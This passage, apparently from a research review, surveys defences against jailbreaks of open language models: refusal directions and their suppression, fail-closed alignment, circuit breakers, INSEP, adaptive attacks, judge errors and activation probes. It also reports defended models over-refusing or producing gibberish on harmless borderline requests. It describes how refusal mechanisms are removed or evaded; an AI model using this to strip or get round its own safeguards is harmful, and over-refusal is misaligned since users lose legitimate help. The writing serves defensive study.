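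In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

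Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, but the style of the refusals changed. One direction led to replies emphasizing that the model was not human, while another led to brief replies that it was confused. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found that all the categories shared a small core of features, while many others were specific to one or a few categories.

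The evidence that different refusal directions act as a single control is weaker than it first appears. The main comparison used interventions so strong that the models refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, which would make any differences between directions hard to see. Results were less uniform when refusal was suppressed. Most directions calculated from a single category removed fewer than a quarter of refusals across the whole test set, while a direction calculated from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%. This supports the idea of a shared core, but it also means that a direction calculated from one kind of refusal can miss much of the rest. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from four different collections, which may help explain why one direction worked so well for them.

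The two sides are partly answering different questions. Models do seem to represent refusal in several ways, but that protects them only if one mechanism takes over when another fails. Coalson and Hong found that this generally doesn't happen. In all four models they checked, suppressing a single direction sharply raised the attack success rate.

### Training backup directions

Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open", because they comply with harmful requests when part of their refusal mechanism fails. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, trains a model to have several mechanisms that can each trigger a refusal. The method repeats three steps ten times:

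1. Find the direction that currently controls refusal.
2. Block that direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, with a penalty for changing its predictions on harmless ones.

The evaluation covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the attacks were optimised against each defended model, which made them harder tests than replaying old prompts. The table averages the results over all five models. The last column covers harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones that sound dangerous.

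| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5% | 70.5–77.8% |

The range in the last row covers all four rival defences that Coalson and Hong tested, with continuous adversarial training at the low end. Fail-closed alignment and latent training did not differ significantly in attack success (p = 0.051), so the clearer advantage of fail-closed models is that they refuse fewer harmless requests.

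The best evidence that the backups work comes from Llama 3 8B. Suppressing all ten directions that training had found raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a control version, training blocked only the latest direction in each round, and suppressing all ten then raised attack success to 97%. Blocking the earlier directions as well therefore forces the model to develop a real alternative.

It is less clear what that alternative is. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the model kept refusing with all ten removed. Something else must have sustained the refusals, and Coalson and Hong suggest it may be a nonlinear mechanism that their search cannot detect. A new gradient-based search on the defended Llama 3 8B did find a direction, and suppressing it worked on 17% of requests, down from 93% on the original model.

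The defence has other gaps. Attacks that supply the start of the model's reply succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on the defended Llama 3 8B, but no more than 5.5% of the time on three of the other models. Attackers who tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request still succeeded on 14% of requests with Llama 2 7B and 12% with Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82% before the defence. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which may refuse differently.

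### Repetitive refusals

Fail-closed alignment is meant to repair a refusal mechanism after it has become concentrated. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces part of the cause of that concentration to training examples that nearly all begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

During training, the gradient for the first token of a refusal, measured at the model's last layer, is

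gᵢ = −w_r + Wpᵢ

Here w_r is the model's output vector for the refusal's first token r, and Wpᵢ is the average of the output vectors for all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions for example i. If every refusal starts with the same token, every gradient contains the same term, −w_r. Training then pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in a similar direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.2, while three equal values give 3. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. Forty refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all start with the same token, and 8 if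 they are split evenly among eight first tokens.

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has also published versions from earlier stages of training, so Labunets could look for when the refusal direction appeared. The model had almost no effective refusal direction before refusal training, but already had one after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. Researchers could not have seen this from the final weights alone.

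Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. For a fair comparison, training for each version stopped at the first saved checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the refusal activations and reduced the damage from suppressing a single direction.

Varying the openings of training refusals would be a very easy improvement, since developers would only have to rewrite those openings. But the evidence comes from one small model and harmless questions, and Labunets did not test attacks that suppress several directions. He considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

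### Defences or a diagnosis?

The newest method tries to make the refusal direction uninformative. INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction. It reduces

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is the average projection of each group and v is its variance. In the two-number example, the averages are 7.8 and 2.8 and each variance is 1.96, so d is 25 / 3.92, or about 6.4. If training brought the averages to within 1 of each other without changing the variances, d would fall to about 0.26. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so it has to keep refusing by some other means.

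Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights to remove refusal and one that supplies the start of the reply. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines low harm with coherent answers, few false refusals and retained knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, compared with 0.517 for latent adversarial training, 0.469 for no defence and 0.391 for ReFAT.

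Including usefulness in the score was a good decision, because latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers on Llama 3.2 1B, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests. The size of INSEP's lead is less certain, because the other defences ran at their default settings. When Brugere and colleagues tuned them on Qwen2.5 7B, the score of the best competitor, a circuit-breaker method, rose from 0.459 to 0.763, not far below INSEP's 0.864. Brugere and colleagues also did not test attackers who retrain the model or search for a new direction optimised against the defended version.

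So far, this research has produced a convincing diagnosis and some promising prototypes. The diagnosis has been tested on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the defences on models with up to 14 billion. Making an open model resist the suppression of a direction blocks only one way of removing its safeguards, and an attacker can still try retraining it. Users of a closed model cannot suppress its directions, so its developer would care mainly about protection against text jailbreaks. Fail-closed alignment has the best evidence of providing that protection, but its main advantage over latent training is that it leaves the model more useful.

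Suppressing a model's refusal direction is already a useful test for defenders. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 2% against the six text jailbreaks. Suppressing that one direction raised attack success to 51.5%, a weakness that the text-based tests had not revealed.

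## How do circuit breakers work, and have they held up?

Most of the defences covered so far teach a model to refuse. If a jailbreak prevents the refusal, nothing inside the model stops it from writing the harmful reply. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, target the harmful reply itself. The developer retrains the model so that its activations change direction when it starts to produce harmful text, which makes the text incoherent.

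Attackers can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but the answer they want stays much the same. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the model's internal states behind that answer are also similar, whichever attack produced it. If so, a developer needs examples of harmful outputs but doesn't have to predict future attacks. Later tests with long conversations have cast doubt on whether the internal states are similar across attacks.

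### Representation rerouting

Their main technique, representation rerouting, comes from representation engineering, a field that reads and alters models' activations. It requires two collections of text:

- The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and replies. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write them, and removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's test requests.
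- The retain set contains text that the model should go on processing as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, it also included examples of refusals, because leaving them out damaged the model's general abilities.

Circuit breaker training is harder with a model that already refuses well, because the model refuses harmful requests and so never enters the states that the training is supposed to reroute. Zou and colleagues worked around this by including harmful replies in the training data without the requests that led to them.

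Training then repeats four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and add an adapter to a second copy. The adapter is a small set of extra weights, and training changes nothing else.
2. Run harmful text through both copies and compare their activations. The rerouting loss is high if the activations still point the same way.
3. Run text from the retain set through both copies. The retain loss is high if the activations have moved apart.
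4. Adjust the adapter to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between the two activations, cut off at zero:

L_reroute = max(0, h · h′ / (|h| |h′|))

Here h is the frozen model's activation for a piece of harmful text, and h′ is the adapted model's activation for the same text. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The table shows the loss for several values of h′.

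| Adapted activation h′ | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

Moving the activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3) barely reduces the loss, because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. At (4, −3) the activation is perpendicular to the original and the loss is zero. Because the loss is cut off at zero, pushing the activation further, until it points in the opposite direction, doesn't reduce the loss any more.

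The retain loss is the distance |h − h′| between the two activations for harmless text. If a harmless activation moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.4), the loss is 0.4. The retain loss is stricter than cosine similarity because it also measures changes in a vector's length.

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where α sets the overall strength. Zou and colleagues used T = 150 for both models, with α = 10 for Llama 3 8B and α = 5 for Mistral 7B. With α = 10, the weights on the two losses start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Early training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful states, and later training puts more effort into preserving everything else.

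With the numbers above, the total loss halfway through training would be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 8.2 if the harmful activation had reached only (4, 3), and 1.0 if it had reached (4, −3).

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on a single A100 processor, a tiny fraction of R2D2's training time. They also tried a technique from unlearning research, steering harmful activations towards one fixed random direction, but that version failed to converge.

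The rerouting loss discourages a harmful activation from pointing in its original direction but doesn't specify a new one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, thousands of directions are perpendicular to the original, and most of them probably encode nothing the later layers can use. This may be why circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Beyond Surface Alignment* because many applications need a clear and prompt refusal. Zou and colleagues suggested steering the activations towards a refusal direction instead, but left this for future work. They also suggested that a developer could detect when a circuit breaker is triggered, stop the reply and show the user an explanation.

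### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, including direct requests with no attack. They used HarmBench's judge and checked its verdicts by hand. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

| Test | Mistral 7B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
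| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

These results were remarkable for 2024, especially because training had not included any of the attacks. R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same tests. With circuit breakers, scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, fell only from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3.

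Circuit breakers made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On 500 such requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. These figures include garbled replies as well as ordinary refusals.

Circuit breakers also worked beyond text conversations. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3 as an AI agent, forcing it to begin its reply by calling a software tool. The model complied with 82% of harmful requests before circuit-breaker training and 14% afterwards. In a model that accepts images, circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks using altered images from 91.0% to 14.3%.

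How well circuit breakers protected a model depended on the harmful examples used in training. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted requests in its own category well but others less reliably. Training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less general protection than training on broad ones such as illegal activities. Developers therefore still have to predict the kinds of harm, even though they may not need to predict the attacks.

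### Long conversations

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single request. Those claims don't cover multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, against the Llama 3 checkpoint that Zou and colleagues released. An automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, only slightly fewer than for the original model.

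To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on the defended model's activations for single requests and replies. It distinguished harmful from harmless text with 99.9% accuracy on examples it had not seen. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies from five multi-turn attacks, which they had carried out by hand to make sure the attacks succeeded.

The classifier labelled fewer words of a reply as harmful when the model had more of the earlier conversation in its context. The words were identical each time, so the context must have changed how the model represented them. By the end of a full conversation, the activations for a harmful reply looked more like the retain-set activations that training had deliberately preserved.

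This is a serious problem for the reasoning behind circuit breakers, because it means the same harmful answer can come from different internal states. Five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the attacks had worked, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. An obvious remedy would be to add long harmful conversations to the circuit-breaker set.

A later test was more favourable to circuit breakers. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B, using HarmBench requests. They compared circuit breakers with their own defence, also called D-Judge, which rewrites the model's replies before the attacker receives them. This is meant to preserve a reply's meaning while misleading the judge model that automated attacks use to choose what to try next.

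| Defence | Crescendo success rate | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 45.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 18.9% | 17.0% |
| D-Judge | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Both | 1.9% | 3.0% |

Circuit breakers made all five attacks less successful. One attack's success rate fell from 50.6% to 12.9%, while another's fell only from 23.9% to 14.9%.

The combined result is better evidence for circuit breakers than their score without D-Judge. If the two defences worked independently, about 4.0% of attacks would get past both (45.6% × 17.0/45.6 × 10.7/45.6). The measured rate of 3.0% is close to that, so circuit breakers seem to stop many attacks that D-Judge misses. However, D-Judge may help less against a person who reads the replies and chooses the next question without a judge model.

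### Retraining from the published recipe

In *AnchorRep*, a paper that proposes a rival defence, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers from the official recipe and reproduced the safety benefit. They tested the retrained models with GCG attacks prepared on other models. None worked on Llama 3 8B, and 1.0% worked on Mistral 7B, compared with about 36% on Mistral without a defence.

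Retraining did not reproduce the released circuit-breaker checkpoint's usefulness score. On MT-Bench, with Llama 3 8B itself as the judge, the original model scored 6.44, the released checkpoint 7.20 and the retrained version 6.24. A gain of 0.76 over the original model would be surprising, since safety training usually makes a model slightly worse.

The released model did not give better answers. In 75% of its replies, it failed to stop when it had finished and invented further turns of the conversation. On one coding question, it began with the same code as the original model, then added an imaginary exchange congratulating itself. The judge gave the original model's reply 5 out of 10 and the longer one 9.

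Wertheizer and colleagues blame a changed setting for the token that ends a turn. This is plausible because the retrained model kept the usual setting and stopped normally, but they did not confirm it by changing only that setting. Their finding doesn't contradict Zou and colleagues, who reported a very small loss on MT-Bench, not a gain. But it means later studies may have overstated the usefulness of circuit breakers if they relied on the released Llama 3 checkpoint.

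The retraining also revealed a larger drawback. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the retrained Llama 3 produced gibberish in reply to 77.1% of harmless requests that sound harmful. For Mistral, they report 22.1% in their main results but 83.1% elsewhere in the paper, so the Mistral figure is less certain.

Gibberish replaced many of Llama 3's refusals on the same requests, and its refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points. A conventional test that counts only refusals would have recorded this as an improvement. Other figures in the paper imply that the undefended model already refused about three-quarters of these requests, so circuit breakers mostly changed how it failed to help.

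The damage also seems concentrated on borderline requests. The retrained Llama 3 lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and about 0.2 on MT-Bench. That fits the original finding that circuit breakers rarely disrupted ordinary conversations. But borderline requests include many legitimate questions about medicine, security and crime, and a model that answers them with nonsense would be hard to sell.

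### A test in which circuit breakers made a model less safe

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared circuit breakers with their own method, which strengthens the parts of a model that contribute to refusal. They used 100 GCG prompts and measured the share of replies that Llama Guard, an automated judge, classified as safe.

| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
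| Mistral 7B | 44% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 65% |

The Mistral result agrees with earlier work that circuit breakers help. But the Llama 3 result implies that GCG's success rate rose from 16% to 35% with circuit breakers, whereas Zou and colleagues originally measured a fall from 44.5% to 2.5%.

There are good reasons to doubt that circuit breakers made Llama 3 less safe. In other tables in the same paper, the undefended model's safety rate under GCG is as low as 72%. Chu and colleagues attribute small discrepancies of this kind to random variation between runs. With only 100 prompts, a drop from 72% to 65% could be due to chance.

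It is also unclear what they tested. They do not state which checkpoint they used, and they describe circuit breakers as steering activations towards a refusal direction, which representation rerouting doesn't do. Either they described the method inaccurately or they tested a different version of it.

### Why the results differ

The choice of attacks explains some of the disagreement, but results also differ for the same attack. Against circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study and 18.9% in Gong and colleagues' study. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose ten harmful goals and ran 20 attacks for each, so a few easy goals could have raised their average considerably. Gong and colleagues used HarmBench requests.

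Attacks of the same type can also differ in strength. Xie and colleagues report that supplying the start of a reply easily defeats existing defences, but Zou and colleagues found that it worked only 3.3% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. They used generic openings and acknowledged that more specific ones can be more effective.

Attacks on this defence are particularly hard to judge. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a model with circuit breakers may appear to comply before its reply turns into nonsense. One judge might count that as a success for the attacker and another as a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated scores did not always match their definition of success. Wertheizer and colleagues checked apparent jailbreaks by hand and rejected those that contained nothing usable, which makes the low attack success rates they report more credible.

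The fault in the released Llama 3 checkpoint may also help explain why Chu and colleagues' odd result appeared on Llama 3 and not on Mistral. A model that keeps writing after it has finished its answer gives a safety judge more text to flag. This explanation is speculative, and it assumes that Chu and colleagues used that checkpoint.

Most of these researchers were also testing a rival defence of their own, so they had more reason to tune that defence carefully than to tune circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had the opposite incentive because they invented circuit breakers. Bullwinkel and colleagues were not promoting a rival defence, but one of them, Mark Russinovich, had helped to develop the Crescendo attack.

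The favourable findings from rivals deserve the most weight, because Wertheizer and colleagues and Gong and colleagues would have had a stronger case for their own methods if circuit breakers had failed. Both groups still found that circuit breakers greatly reduced successful attacks. Together with the original results, this is good evidence that circuit breakers protect models of this size against many text jailbreaks. The evidence on multi-turn attacks is too inconsistent to tell whether circuit breakers help a lot or a little.

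Stronger attacks on a model's internal states defeat circuit breakers, so they offer little protection once the weights are public. The developer of a closed model could still reasonably add circuit breakers as one layer of defence, but would need to train them on long conversations and replace garbled replies with clear refusals.

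## Do defences tested on small open models survive stronger tests?

Most of the success rates given so far come from testing models of 1 to 8 billion parameters against attacks that predate the defence. Someone attacking a deployed model could study its defences first, and the model would probably be far larger. If the defences fail under those conditions, published results overstate the benefit of open-weight research.

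### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect prompts that broke earlier models and count how many still work. A more demanding test is to run a standard automated attack, such as GCG, on the defended model. The designers of these attacks did not have this defence in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it.

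If the judge makes no mistakes, a fixed set of attacks can only understate the danger. Let S be the attacks in the test and A all the attacks that someone with the same resources could devise. Then

max ASR(a) over a in S ≤ max ASR(a) over a in A

because every attack in S is also in A. The gap may be very large. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that public collections of attacks are small, that developers often build defences around the same examples, and that real attackers will try something new. They tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The 12 included circuit breakers, which stopped none of the attacks on HarmBench requests.

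The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training. They write that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it searches for new perturbations throughout training, as these three methods do, and only against the kind of attack it searches for. The three methods might therefore survive stronger attacks of that kind. However, Data Sentinel, a detector that also used a minimax objective, was among the defences that failed.

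Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT with an attack whose inventors call it adaptive. The attack succeeded on every request to the undefended Phi-3-Mini and on none to the CAT version. But they ran it with the inventors' published commands, so it was not adapted to CAT.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests a defence that checks a model's activations for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak. JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack averaged 46.2% across five configurations and reached 53.4% in the strongest. Against the complete system, which also tries to counteract the jailbreaks it detects, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples did not fix the problem, which suggests that the fault lies in the design. *EvalSafetyGap*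 (2026), a survey that covers R2D2, CAT and circuit breakers, reports that jailbreak defences are repeatedly found to remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### Chat templates

Even a test with a strong attack can mislead if researchers measure safety and usefulness under different conditions. Chat products put markers, called a chat template, around each message to show who wrote it, and users normally can't see these markers or turn them off. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier tests of R2D2 used the template when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness, so they missed many of its refusals of harmless requests.

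R2D2 behaved very differently with and without its chat template. Without the template, it scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly more than the 60.3% for Zephyr, an undefended model built on the same base model. With the template, the GCG attack failed on all 40 test requests. Each result looks good alone, but with the template R2D2 also answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests. It refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while undefended models such as Mistral and Zephyr refused none.

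CAT had a milder version of the same problem. After CAT, Zephyr refused 217 of the MMLU questions, and Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of the harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

Measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests takes little compute, because it needs only one reply per request and no attack. Yet Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that many papers on defences report only tests of knowledge and ability. More recently, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reported that adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut attack success by 40 percentage points on two models, but did not measure how many harmless requests those models then refused.

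### Output length and other settings

Mazeika and colleagues measured an effect of reply length of up to 30% with judges that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. If a model starts to comply and then declines after 100 tokens, a test that cuts the reply off at 50 tokens would record a successful attack, while one that allows 512 would record a failed one.

HarmBench's fixed limit of 512 tokens solves this only for researchers who follow it, and Beyer and colleagues found that the field still had no common standard. They recommend judging the whole reply, up to the point where the model stops, because that is closest to what a user would receive.

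Other settings matter at least as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, all of which a careful researcher might choose:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Template recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Meta's template, with the weights stored less precisely | 71% |
| No system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) | 47% |

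The 38-point range is larger than many of the reported differences between rival defences, so comparisons across papers are unreliable, especially since they may not state which settings they used.

Small samples add more uncertainty. If a defence stops all 40 attacks in a test the size of CAT's, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate extends to almost 9%. A test this small cannot reliably rank two strong defences, but it can detect a large effect. CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, a drop that chance could not plausibly explain. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests can detect large effects. Small tests also let university groups try more ideas.

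### Judges that make mistakes

Most of the problems described so far make defences look better than they are, but automated judges can make them look worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 replies from four open models under attack. An automated judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also describes harmless ratings as the most common.) On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

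Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. Best-of-N, for example, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly record at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts.

A judge model can also miss successful jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a small judge could agree with a frontier model on nearly four-fifths of replies and still under-report successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 20. Most of the replies were refusals, which are easy to classify, so the overall agreement rate hid the failure.

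Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so judge errors do not explain why so many defences failed. The smaller differences between defences in other studies are less trustworthy unless somebody has read the models' replies.

### Larger models

Researchers test defences on small models mainly because testing takes so much computing power. With its standard settings, GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes to attack a single request. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 hours of processor time on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and did not have enough computing power to try models with 70 billion. Test models have grown somewhat since then. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tested a defence on eight open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still about 100 times larger than the largest of those.

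Extrapolating from small models would be safer if size made little difference. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that it didn't affect robustness within model families, except that the largest models reproduced more copyrighted text, probably because smaller ones could not remember it. Later studies have not found a steady trend either:

- In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were of intermediate size, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters.
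- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that larger models tended to be safer, but with only seven models the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.12).
- *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to some automated attacks.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that among safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each larger model was harder to break with GCG. This conflicts with *JailBound*, where the 14-billion-parameter version was the easiest in the family to break. The two studies used different attacks, so size may help against some attacks and not others.

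All these comparisons use models as their developers released them, so they don't show whether a defence that works at 8 billion parameters would also work at 800 billion. Howe and colleagues come closest to testing this by repeating adversarial training on models of many sizes, mostly on simple classification tasks such as detecting spam. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

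They also compared the costs to each side. The relationship they found is roughly

C_attack = k × C_defence^b

where C_defence is the computation spent on adversarial training and C_attack is what an attacker then needs to reach a given success rate. For every model size they studied, b was below 1, which favours attackers. If b were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled the training would only double the attacker's costs. But k increased with model size, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of sufficiently large models might eventually gain the advantage. This is encouraging for developers of very large models, though the evidence comes from much smaller ones and mostly from tasks far simpler than open-ended conversation.

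### Reasoning models and agents

Leading models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and many can use software tools. Both abilities give attackers new ways to attack that the original tests of R2D2, CAT and circuit breakers mostly did not cover. No one appears to have published a test of these three defences on a reasoning model, or on an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

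Tests of other defences on reasoning models have had mixed results. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained five models to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain version. Activation consistency training stopped nearly all attacks, adaptive or not, on most of the models. A related method, BCT, did much worse against adaptive attacks. In *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), an older defence held one attack on reasoning models to a 1% success rate but let another reach 85%.

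Studies of reasoning models sometimes use small ones. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) compared defences on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust to attacks on the reasoning itself. A defence's success against such attacks on a small model could therefore give false confidence about a larger one.

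*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models that use tools. It tested 34 open and closed models in simulated steps of an AI agent's work. Larger models were not meaningfully safer with reasoning off, and were modestly safer with it on. Reasoning made most models safer, but not the very smallest. The best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 14th. The gap between open and closed models is hard to interpret because companies often put filters around closed models, while the open models in this test had none.

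This study also shows how much a fixed test depends on the quality of its attacks. Volunteers submitted 194,331 attacks, and Bazinska and colleagues selected the 210 that worked best across seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, those attacks scored 0.56 on average, while a weaker set that the team released publicly scored 0.18. Someone testing only with the public set could conclude that the models were about three times safer.

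*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested a defence on a large, tool-using open model with 70 billion parameters. The defence aims to stop prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. It reduced the success rate of these attacks from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. But when Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack against it on the same test, 96% of attempts succeeded. The original result is therefore weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker, even though it came from a more realistic model.

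### The value of a refuted defence

Supporters of open weights can reply that outsiders' ability to discover these failures is itself a benefit. Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, and in the same year Xhonneux and colleagues found its excessive refusals by chatting with the published model. Derya and Sunar needed Llama 3's activations to design their attack on JBShield. Similar work on closed models is harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded them partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

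Strong tests do not always require public weights, however. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was Model Armor, a proprietary filter from Google, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so an outsider might have found the attack more difficult. Nasr and colleagues also ask researchers to publish code and make new defences easy for others to attack, which a developer could do through an interface without releasing weights.

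A refutation is most useful when it changes a developer's decision. A company considering JBShield, for example, could now choose another defence or avoid relying on JBShield alone. A refutation can also lead to a better design. Derya and Sunar used what they learned to build a replacement, and their best adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation. That is promising, but they designed both the defence and the attack, so another team should try to break the replacement.

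The benefit is much smaller if no developer was going to use the defence, or if developers ignore the result. It is hard to find a documented case of a company dropping a defence because of a paper like these, though companies rarely explain such decisions. A refutation can also come too late for open models that people have already downloaded.

Some refutations only correct a mistake that earlier open-weight research introduced. If a company trusts a weak defence because of one paper and stops trusting it because of another, it ends up roughly where it would have been without either. The gain is greater if the company would otherwise have invented a similar defence itself and deployed it without a serious outside test.

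## Which of this research protects closed models today?

Activation probes are the best-documented case of open-model research reaching commercial products. They are small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of harmful use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Google had put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic published results from a similar system that it had run on real Claude traffic. There is much less evidence that closed models use circuit breakers or adversarial training on embeddings.

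### How a probe works

A probe multiplies each of the activations for a token by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To train a probe, a developer records the model's activations on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until the probabilities fit the labels.

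Suppose that w is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction in the earlier two-number example, and that b is −5.3, which puts the dividing line halfway between the harmful and harmless averages.

| Request | Activation | w · h + b | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (5, 6) | 2.5 | 92% |
| Average harmless request | (2, 2) | −2.5 | 8% |
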